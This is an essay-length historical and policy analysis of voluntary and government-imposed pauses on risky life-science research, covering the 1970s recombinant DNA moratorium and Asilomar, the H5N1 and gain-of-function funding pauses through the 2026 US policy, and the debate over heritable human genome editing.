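Scientists also had a financial reason to comply. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. The NIH did not make the pause a condition of its grants, but the letter had asked it to set up a committee to write guidelines. A scientist who ignored the letter risked antagonising the agency that would soon judge the same work.

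The permitted experiments made the wait easier, because Hogness and Davis could still do important work in the field they had agreed to restrict. Hogness was the first outsider to receive Cohen's plasmid, and by late 1974 he had used it to clone fruit fly DNA. In November Davis reported splicing DNA into a virus that infects bacteria.

The pause did stop experiments that scientists wanted to do. David Baltimore, another signatory, set aside polio studies that would have used the new technique. The microbiologist Stanley Falkow, who was with Cohen and Boyer when they planned their first experiment, had hoped to use the method to isolate a toxin gene. The pause is therefore a better test of restraint than the American policy on germ-line therapy, which for years had little to prevent.

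Most members probably faced something closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma. They worried about harming their own staff as well as the public, and nobody would make much money from a forbidden experiment within seven months. But each group needed to be confident that the others would hold back. A written promise from the leading groups, most of whose members knew each other, was an easy way to provide that confidence.

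### The evidence on compliance

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that "the moratorium was universally observed". Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine use the same words. None of the three gives evidence, and Berg and the biochemist Maxine Singer had helped organise the meeting that ended the pause. Cook-Deegan says, more cautiously, that there were no known violations.

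Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the lack of known violations is weak evidence of compliance by itself. But an academic scientist had little to gain from a secret breach, because getting credit for the result meant publishing it, which would have exposed the breach. Someone could have started early and published after the pause, but the head start would have been at most a few months. Widespread cheating therefore seems unlikely, though the evidence doesn't show that every laboratory complied.

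The pause had critics. Watson soon called himself a "jackass" for having signed, and wanted the halt lifted with or without guidelines. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, feared that the debate would alarm the public and lead to restrictions on all research. As far as anyone knows, the critics still observed the pause.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The promised meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed not to publish anything until the meeting ended. The scientists were still deadlocked on the last evening, when lawyers warned them that they could be personally liable for an accident. Berg later said the lawyers had "put the fear of God into the audience". He and the other organisers wrote their proposals overnight, and nearly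 everyone accepted them the next morning.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the pause with containment that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. At the lowest of four levels, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. The highest level required airlocks, showers on leaving and treated exhaust air. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria and plasmids that could barely multiply outside the laboratory.

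| Experiment | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar statement, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding toxin genes to bacteria | Defer | Defer |
| Giving dangerous bacteria new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Allow at the moderate or high level |
| Joining animal virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Allow at the moderate level, usually with weakened bacteria |
| Cloning DNA from mammals or birds | Weigh carefully | Allow at the moderate level, with weakened bacteria |
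| Cloning DNA from frogs or insects | Weigh carefully | Allow at the low level, with the safest bacteria available |
| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes | No separate rule | Defer |

For mammalian genes, the rules became stricter when the pause ended. In late 1974, a laboratory could have cloned rat DNA in ordinary *E. coli* without breaking the agreement. After Asilomar, it was supposed to use weakened bacteria, which scientists were still developing. The participants promised to share the bacteria freely with other laboratories, so that safety would not depend on which group had made them.

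As soon as the Asilomar meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted its statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The full guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, scientists had to confirm that the bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals. Funding conditions had now replaced the seven-month pause, and the NIH could enforce them by withdrawing money from a laboratory that broke the rules.

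### A patent filed during the pause

Two of the signatories were seeking a patent. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read a *New York Times* article about the frog DNA experiment and its possible uses in medicine. He persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should not leave the profits to industry. Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June, about a month before the Berg letter appeared. Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the pause and shortly before the legal deadline for filing.

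The agreement covered only experiments, so the patent application did not break it. But the application created an awkward conflict of interest, which Yi documents from letters of the time. Morrow and another collaborator, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers saying they were not co-inventors. In January 1975 Morrow asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work that the NIH had largely funded. He also wrote to Berg, who was preparing for Asilomar. On 10 February Reimers reported that Stanford's biochemists worried about how it would look for the university to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow".

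Stanford's lawyer replied that neither Cohen nor Boyer would profit personally. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety, and most participants at Asilomar seem not to have known about the patent. Helling knew, and later recalled that Cohen refused to discuss it with him there.

In August 1974 Reimers assured the NIH that Stanford would try to prevent misuse of the invention. By June 1976 Cohen was saying companies would have to follow the NIH guidelines to get a licence. This would have made Stanford a gatekeeper for private research. But Reimers thought the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint, and Yi finds little evidence that the patent made research safer.

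On 31 March 1975 the patent office provisionally accepted most of Stanford's claims to the method. Boyer had been thinking about making human insulin since 1974, and the decision encouraged him to found a company. He and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, started Genentech in April 1976, fourteen months after Asilomar.

Yi concludes that the moratorium failed to deal with emerging commercial motives. This is a fair criticism of how scientists handled the patent, but there is no sign that commerce led anyone to break the pause. Reimers and Boyer already saw the possibility of profit, though an actual product was still years away. A seven-month delay mattered little on that timescale, so commercial competition hardly tested the agreement.

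### The race to clone the insulin gene

By 1977 several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin. Axel Ullrich, who worked in Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF, was trying to clone the rat gene. In mid-January the NIH committee provisionally approved a new plasmid, pBR322, but scientists could not use it until the NIH director had certified it. Ullrich, who had been in the country for six months, apparently misunderstood the difference between approval and certification and began his experiments with the plasmid. Another UCSF researcher, Peter Seeburg, used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

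Ullrich's laboratory learned on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified. It continued working with the clones and confirmed on 2 March that one of them contained the insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed the clones on 19 March, after a senior colleague discussed the problem with the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with pMB9, a plasmid that the NIH's director certified on 18 April. On 23 May the laboratory's leaders announced their success at a press conference without mentioning the breach.

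The public learned of it on 30 September from Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so quickly when a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar work. Some people suspected that the experiment had not been done as published, because it was complete only three weeks after pMB9 was certified. Investigations by UCSF and the NIH led to no further action. In 1995 a federal judge questioned the findings of both, and some facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote in 1997.

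The original mistake was probably innocent, and it did not put anyone in danger. Tests in May 1977 showed that pBR322 was safer than the plasmid Ullrich used afterwards, and the NIH certified pBR322 in July. The decision to continue after 4 February is harder to excuse. It fits with an observer's account of Boyer's laboratory at about that time, when young scientists were competing so intensely that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

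Commercial pressure was one of several causes. The scientists also wanted to be first, the rules were complicated, and the NIH office that administered them admitted it was badly understaffed. Still, Ullrich's laboratory had more to lose from a delay in 1977 than most laboratories had in 1974. The case also shows that the lack of known violations during the pause is weak evidence of compliance, because even under written rules, and with NIH officials aware of the problem, the public didn't hear about it for more than six months.

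Genentech found a legal way to avoid the delay. Goodman at UCSF and Walter Gilbert at Harvard wanted to clone natural human insulin DNA, which required a P4 laboratory. Boyer did not want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. The strict rules existed because natural DNA might contain unknown fragments of viruses, so they did not apply to a synthetic gene. Riggs later said that the controversy had changed the plan.

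Genentech and its partners announced in December 1977 that they had used this method to make somatostatin, a human hormone, and they produced insulin in September 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech. The rules had helped make the synthetic gene an attractive substitute, and it probably reduced the risk as well as the delay.

Private companies also had the advantage that they did not have to follow the NIH guidelines when they used their own money, because the guidelines applied to government-funded research. Critics had raised this at an NIH hearing in 1976. Some cities imposed their own rules, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, but none of the bills before Congress became law. By late 1978 the NIH was already relaxing its guidelines on DNA from higher organisms.

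### What the scientists left off the agenda

Critics have long complained that the scientists treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. When Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting, he excluded the genetic engineering of people and the use of the technique in weapons from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers who attended, told the scientists they were not competent to weigh the risks of experiments against the benefits, because that was a decision for society.

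Berg and Singer replied that they had left these subjects out on purpose, because there was too little time and they thought it premature to debate applications that were still speculative. Berg later added that the scientists had to deal first with the danger they had raised, since people were already planning the experiments. He thought other issues could wait until they were closer and easier to assess.

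The reply is reasonable on human genetic engineering, which was a long way off in 1975. It is weaker on commercial interests, because Stanford had applied for its patent three months before the meeting and Berg knew about it. Still, adding patents to the agenda might have prevented the organisers from reaching agreement. Almost everyone at Asilomar had a reason to want safe laboratories, but the patent divided even the people who had invented the technique. In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for newer disputes, which he thought often involved economic self-interest and deep ethical disagreement.

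## Control of research money in the influenza and gain-of-function pauses, 2012–2026

In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a pause partly modelled on the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s. The NIH had paid for most recombinant DNA research at that time but left the scientists to halt it themselves. In 2012 the agency joined the influenza pause on its first day. The US government then used its research money to stop similar experiments in 2014, 2025 and 2026.

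In a gain-of-function experiment, scientists change an organism so that it acquires a new property or a stronger version of an old one. The policy debate concerns the small share of these experiments that could make a virus or other microbe deadlier, more contagious or able to infect new species. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, thinks that using the same term for both complicated American policy for a decade. In *Gain of function experiments* (2014), a published debate among scientists, one contributor objected that people were using the term "somewhat pejoratively" for a few influenza studies.

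### The researchers' pause on H5N1

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. By late 2011, two laboratories had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one laboratory, at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. NIH funded both. Before either group could publish, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out key details, in case someone used them to make a weapon.

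Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced a 60-day pause on 20 January in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*. They agreed not to do anything likely to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or to experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. The 39 signatories came from at least eight countries, according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu moratorium pause refreshes*, and some worked for the NIH or the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

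The rest of influenza research continued. *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw* (Butler, 2012) reports that Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded both studies, stressed that the pause affected only a handful of groups, most of them with NIH grants. It also describes the United States as the main funder of such work. So when the NIH (2012) announced that it and other federal agencies would also abide by the pause, most of the affected groups, which had already promised to pause, lost a source of money for the paused work.

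CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) reported that Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, said sixty days was unlikely to be enough. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. The pause would now end when governments acted, rather than on a fixed date, and governments had no particular reason to hurry.

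By June several signatories wanted to restart, and Fauci wanted some research to start before the final US policy was ready. A month later he was more cautious, telling a meeting of flu researchers that federal agencies could not yet support lifting the pause for government-funded studies. Fouchier replied that some signatories did not depend on American money and worked in countries that were planning no new rules (CIDRAP News, *Fauci urges continuing pause on risky H5N1 studies*, 2012). In October, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) proposed that scientists resume wherever their own governments and institutions had approved the work, and argued that it was unreasonable to wait for every country to decide.

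The original 39 scientists and one more ended the pause on those terms on 23 January 2013. They listed the Netherlands and China among the countries that were ready, while the United States and Japan were still reviewing their rules. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reported that Kawaoka had to wait for the American guidelines. Fouchier planned to restart within weeks, but could resume only the experiments that the NIH did not fund.

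The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, issued its rules four weeks later. A proposal to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals now had to meet seven criteria and pass a review above the level of the NIH. The research had to address an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally. Epstein considers this last requirement the most important. If a pathogen would never evolve naturally, people are unlikely to face it unless a laboratory makes it, so research on it creates a danger and offers little protection.

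### Whether anyone broke the pause

There is no known breach of the pause, but one study raised the question of whether one had occurred. In May 2013 a group at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China reported that it had made hybrid flu viruses, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. Hualan Chen, the senior scientist, had signed the 2012 letter. The researchers said they had finished all the experiments before the pause began. The pause kept them from testing the viruses in ferrets, the usual next step, according to CIDRAP News' *Lab-made H5N1-H1N1 viruses spread in guinea pigs* (2013).

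If the Harbin group's dates are right, it put off work it could have done, which is better evidence of restraint than the lack of known breaches. But the group reported those dates itself, and the pause had no inspectors. Nine months into the pause, *The H5N1 Moratorium Controversy and Debate* (Casadevall and Shenk, 2012) could say only that the work had "presumably not resumed".

### Suspicions about its purpose

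The January letter mentioned a pause in experiments but no delay in publishing the two papers. Fouchier acknowledged that he and the other organisers worried that a government might stop this kind of research. In March the advisory board reversed its position after seeing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June, while the pause was still in force.

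Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, thought the researchers had wanted time to persuade people that the work was safe. *The Moratorium on H5N1 Bioengineering Research* (Sandman, 2013) called the pause "a communication strategy" and said it had never been a significant safety precaution. It bound only the signatories and scientists who had or wanted US public money, and he expected them to go back to work without much stricter precautions. The record partly supports him. The letter listed explaining the benefits of the research as a purpose of the pause, and Butler reported that the February meeting had also led to a public-relations campaign.

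When the pause ended, no independent body had weighed the risks of the research against its benefits. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, criticized this and said that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. In an editorial, *Nature*, which had published Kawaoka's study, also regretted the lack of an independent analysis, but it credited the pause with better explanations of safety measures and closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits.

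None of this proves that the pause got the papers published. The board said it was judging revised versions, and it might have reached the same decision without a pause. Sandman's description also leaves out how much research the pause delayed. The signatories included most of the groups then doing the work, and they stopped for a year instead of the planned two months. Researchers were ready to do the experiments, but the signatories did little during the pause to find out whether the work should go ahead.

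### Objections to stopping the research

Supporters of the H5N1 experiments said that knowing which genetic changes helped the virus spread would let health officials recognise a dangerous strain in birds before it reached people. Fouchier and his co-authors argued that the research was essential for pandemic preparedness and that governments could not judge the natural threat without more of it. Four public health scientists had already written in *Science* in June 2012 that predictions from such results were "highly speculative" and that surveillance of bird flu was patchy, with samples sometimes going unsequenced for years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute, later added that flu could become transmissible in so many ways that a few laboratory examples were of little use in predicting which would occur in nature.

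Casadevall, the founding editor of the journal *mBio*, and Shenk, who chaired its publisher's publications board, were sympathetic to the research but thought its supporters had not adequately answered whether safer methods could supply the same information. They suggested comparing natural strains and developing weakened viruses for laboratory use. This would have given researchers a substitute, much as weakened bacteria did after Asilomar. In the editorial, they also warned that long interruptions and fights over publication could drive young scientists out of the field, a loss that would remain after the research resumed.

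The risk of an accident was just as contentious. In PBS NewsHour's *Experts Weigh in on Bird Flu Research* (2012), the Columbia University virologist Vincent Racaniello called stopping the work an overreaction. He said that scientists had handled dangerous microbes under similar conditions for years without a disaster, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably not spread among people. Ebright replied that infected laboratory workers had accidentally released pathogens before. Ilaria Capua, an Italian flu researcher who had signed the pause, worried less about the existing laboratories than about how many more would have such viruses if funders kept supporting the research. She asked what would happen when 200 laboratories had them.

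In 2014, Racaniello's argument from experience became harder to make. US government laboratories disclosed that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. None of these mistakes involved gain-of-function research or caused a pandemic. But they happened at the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country.

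Two groups of scientists then issued competing statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, said researchers could work safely and the results were often too unpredictable for such an assessment to be accurate. The point about unpredictability is a reasonable warning against false precision, but it doesn't justify going ahead. If nobody can estimate the benefits, researchers can't show that the benefits outweigh even a small chance of a pandemic.

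### The funding pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make certain viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. These were influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause also covered relevant research that already had government money, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned while the pause was in effect.

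The 2012 signatories chose which experiments to stop and decided together when to resume them. Grant holders made neither decision in 2014, when, as the law professor Hank Greely wrote in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the government imposed the pause. The experiments remained legal, and a laboratory with private or foreign money could continue them. But a laboratory that relied on the NIH could not turn to another agency for the money, because the pause covered every federal agency.

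Agency heads could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The wording was narrow, since even necessary work had to wait if a delay would do no harm, but the exception was applied more broadly. According to press reports when the pause ended, it had stopped 21 projects, and the NIH had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so nearly half resumed before the pause was over. The exemptions may well have been justified, because research on treatments and vaccines sometimes requires changing a virus. Because of such exemptions, the number of projects a funder stops at the start can exaggerate how much research it prevents.

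The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. In that time the government held two international symposia, paid a contractor for a risk-benefit study and asked the biosecurity board for recommendations. In December 2017 HHS lifted the pause and adopted a review framework that covered more than the three named viruses. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the framework defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A panel of HHS officials had to review proposals to create an enhanced version by making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

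*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. The number may be small because few researchers proposed such work, or because the NIH referred too few of their proposals. Critics believe the latter. It's impossible to tell from the panel's record, which contains only the proposals the agency chose to send.

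The best-known dispute of this kind concerns coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Britschgi writes that the NIH continued to fund gain-of-function research there during the 2014 pause and that the HHS panel never reviewed it. NIH officials maintained that the experiments did not meet the government's definition. Both the pause and the framework depended on what scientists expected an experiment to produce, so the people who judged a project had to predict its result. The researchers on a project usually know the most about its likely result, but they also have the most to lose if it falls under the restrictions.

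### Executive Order 14292 and the missing projects

On 5 May 2025, the day before a new policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days. He also directed them to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China, and to suspend federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the replacement was ready. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had both said that such research created the virus behind the Covid-19 pandemic, a claim that remains disputed.

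The order's definition was much broader than the 2014 one. It covered research that could make any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible and that "could result in significant societal consequences". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that the NIH told grant holders to review their own research for projects that might qualify. In June, the agency issued a notice suspending existing grants.

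In July the NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 projects. Many involved bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Even critics of gain-of-function research thought the list made little sense. Ebright accused the NIH's virology staff of having "nullified" the order by leaving their projects out. He said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the definition and should have stopped.

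The omissions look odd, since the debate had been about viruses for more than a decade. But Ebright inferred motives from a list, and Britschgi cites no document showing that staff deliberately hid projects. Some staff may have read a vague definition narrowly while colleagues in other departments read it broadly. Either deliberate hiding or inconsistent reading would make the order less effective, because the White House could threaten to withhold money but needed scientists and grant managers to find the right projects.

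The dispute was more awkward because Jeffery Taubenberger, whom the administration had put in charge of Fauci's old institute, had signed the 2012 pause and had long supported gain-of-function research. The NIH first said that he would lead reforms there to prohibit the dangerous work, and later that he would play no role in directing the policy. In August the agency dismissed two advisers who favoured tighter restrictions. One of them, the geneticist Bryce Nickels, said the internal arguments had been about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The 2 September deadline passed without a policy.

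### The prohibition of July 2026

The United States Government (2026) released its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 28 July, almost eleven months late. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy forbids federal funding for such research, at home or abroad, but does not make the research a crime. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a shift from rules based on a list of pathogens to a test of what the research could cause.

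| Measure | Research it covered | Who made the first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The signatories |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Funding agencies |
| Review framework, 2017 | Enhancing any likely pandemic pathogen | Funding agencies |
| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | Seven kinds of dangerous change to any infectious agent or toxin | Grant holders and NIH staff |
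| Federal policy, 2026 | Seven similar kinds of change, including the creation of mirror-image organisms | Researchers and their institutions |

Under the 2026 policy, research counts as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include greater harm or transmissibility, resistance to treatment, and the re-creation of an extinct agent. If a project only "could potentially" lead to such an outcome, an agency may fund it after an independent panel confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

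A project's eligibility for funding therefore depends on whether its risk is substantial or only potential. The policy does not define "substantial risk". It calls an outcome "potential" if experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which could describe much ordinary research on infectious disease. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments, so even deciding whether the ban applies may involve the kind of judgement that Scientists for Science thought unreliable. Agencies can request a faster review in a public health emergency or when the research is critical to national security. Purely computational research remains eligible unless it involves a listed foreign entity, even if scientists use software to design new biological agents.

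A researcher who finds that a project may be dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the oversight or reporting rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Few experiments could be worth that loss to a university. Researchers still have to classify their own work in writing, but the independent panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. The penalties may lead a cautious university to abandon harmless research, and they give a determined researcher a strong reason to describe an experiment so that it falls outside the definition of dangerous work.

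Agencies have 90 days, until the second half of October 2026, to set up the panel, and 120 days, until the second half of November, to publish their instructions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects the NIH flagged in 2025 will stay suspended until both are in place. By then, some will have been suspended for more than a year without anyone deciding whether they were dangerous.

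The government can extend its influence somewhat beyond the research it pays for. An institution that receives federal life-science money must also check its privately funded projects and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous ones every year, but it does not automatically have to stop them. According to the policy, ending all such research by American organisations would require legislation. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Ignoring that advice may count against them if they later apply for federal money, but this is little deterrent to a company that never intends to apply.

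## Professional condemnation and uneven national law in heritable genome editing

Withholding public money does little to stop a company with private investors, and several such companies now hope to edit the genes of human embryos. Since 2015 scientists have tried to prevent anyone from turning an edited embryo into a child, mainly by declaring it irresponsible, but one scientist did it in 2018.

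Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point, usually with a tool called CRISPR. When doctors edit the blood or liver cells of an existing patient, the patient's children do not inherit the change. US regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment of this kind, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023. In heritable editing, a clinic would edit sperm, eggs or an early embryo and then start a pregnancy, and the child could pass the change to descendants. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) distinguishes heritable editing from laboratory research on edited embryos that nobody implants, which some countries allow.

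The editing tool can change DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can test a few cells, but testing all of them would destroy the embryo. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) gives the example of an edit meant to prevent liver disease, which might fail if the unedited cells formed the liver.

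### The calls for restraint in 2015

In March 2015, amid rumours that researchers had already edited human embryos, Edward Lanphier and four co-authors asked scientists to agree not to do so, even for research. They feared that a public outcry would hold back treatments for existing patients, according to Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists*. Lanphier chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group whose members develop such treatments. In *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?*, the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, called their proposal the strongest then circulating.

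Another group of 18, including David Baltimore and the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, took a milder position and wanted countries to "strongly discourage" the creation of edited babies until someone identified "responsible uses", if any (news report reposted by scienceuna, 2019). *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* notes that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium the same year.

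The request to stop laboratory research had little effect. Later in 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University in China published the first experiment in editing the genes of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper, but a third journal accepted it. More than ten similar papers followed within five years.

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Baltimore chaired the organising committee, which included Doudna and Paul Berg, who had led the recombinant DNA pause. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The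 committee said any use would also need regulatory oversight.

The committee did not say who would decide when these conditions had been met. It asked the academies to create a permanent forum to discuss proposals and make recommendations, but left the decisions to each country. A scientist who believed his method was safe enough and had public support therefore did not have to convince any international body.

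Societal consensus is especially hard to judge. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise have at birth. But in 16 of those countries, most people considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, an investor and a company founder have both cited the favourable result to argue for embryo editing, but an opponent could cite the finding on misuse.

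Expert opinion was also becoming more permissive. In 2017 a report from the US academies suggested that heritable editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases, and called for neither a moratorium nor a ban. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* cites the German Ethics Council's observation that experts at first rejected heritable editing because its risks were unknown, but later tended to say they would accept it once those risks were understood. Both positions ruled out a pregnancy at the time, but the newer one was easier to read as encouragement to prepare for one.

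### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He had altered the CCR5 gene to make the girls resistant to the virus, though there is still no proof that it worked. A third edited child came from the same project.

The journalist Jon Cohen (2019) reported in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* that at least six scientists had known that He Jiankui planned to implant edited embryos or had already done so. They kept it secret because he asked them to. Some Western scientists had collaborated with him, according to BioEdge. Colleagues are often the only people who can discover a breach like this in time to stop it, but these scientists had no obvious place to report it. *Nature* later suggested creating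 a way for scientists to flag dangerous research.

The wish for credit probably discouraged scientists from secretly breaching the recombinant DNA pause, but He Jiankui expected his colleagues to admire what he had done. Instead he lost his funding, his laboratory and his ability to publish in journals. Doudna told Scientific American, in *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes*, that it was unclear whether he had foreseen such consequences, and the 2015 summit committee had not listed any.

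In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. The offence did not depend on gene editing, and China only later amended its civil and criminal codes to prohibit implanting edited embryos. Zou and colleagues add that the responsible ethics committee had not followed the rules.

In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of the Hong Kong summit recalled their earlier position that clinical use would be irresponsible. They still considered the risks too great, but added that it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials.

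He had no agreement to sign, so he is more accurately described as an outsider who bypassed the restraint than as a member who abandoned it. It is harder to tell whether his punishment deterred anyone else. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports no known births of edited children after his by mid-2025.

Public disgrace did not change the minds of the scientists most openly willing to edit embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness and said that parents should make the decision. He did not go ahead because the Russian authorities had not approved it. Since his release, He Jiankui has promised to continue his work on embryos, but in 2025 the Chinese government was holding his passport. Governments, rather than colleagues, seem to have been the main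 obstacle for both men. Other scientists may have quietly dropped similar plans after seeing what happened to He, but nobody can know how many.

### The 2019 proposal for a fixed term

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. They included Eric Lander, Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. Under their proposal, laboratory research and the treatment of existing patients could continue.

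After the fixed period, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in an open international assessment and had broad support at home. The notice period might last two years, according to WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*. The proposal provided a procedure for restarting, which the 2015 summit had not. But it left each government to judge its own case, and Lander expected the only penalty to be "international opprobrium".

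Several prominent scientists refused to support the call, although they agreed that nobody should yet make edited babies. Baltimore saw no need for a moratorium and thought the dispute was about semantics. George Daley, the dean of Harvard Medical School, asked how long a moratorium should last and who would end it, and worried that it would encourage harsher laws. Helen O'Neill of University College London said that national laws already amounted to a ban, and that a formal moratorium could cause useful research to lose funding.

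Doudna feared that a moratorium would drive scientists into hiding. The proposal suggested a term and a procedure for going ahead, yet she also complained that it had no definite length and no route to responsible use. She made a stronger case for international rules that set out in advance what scientists would lose by breaking them. The Harvard geneticist George Church likewise called for better "carrots and sticks". He Jiankui's case supports them both, since condemnation came only after the twins were born.

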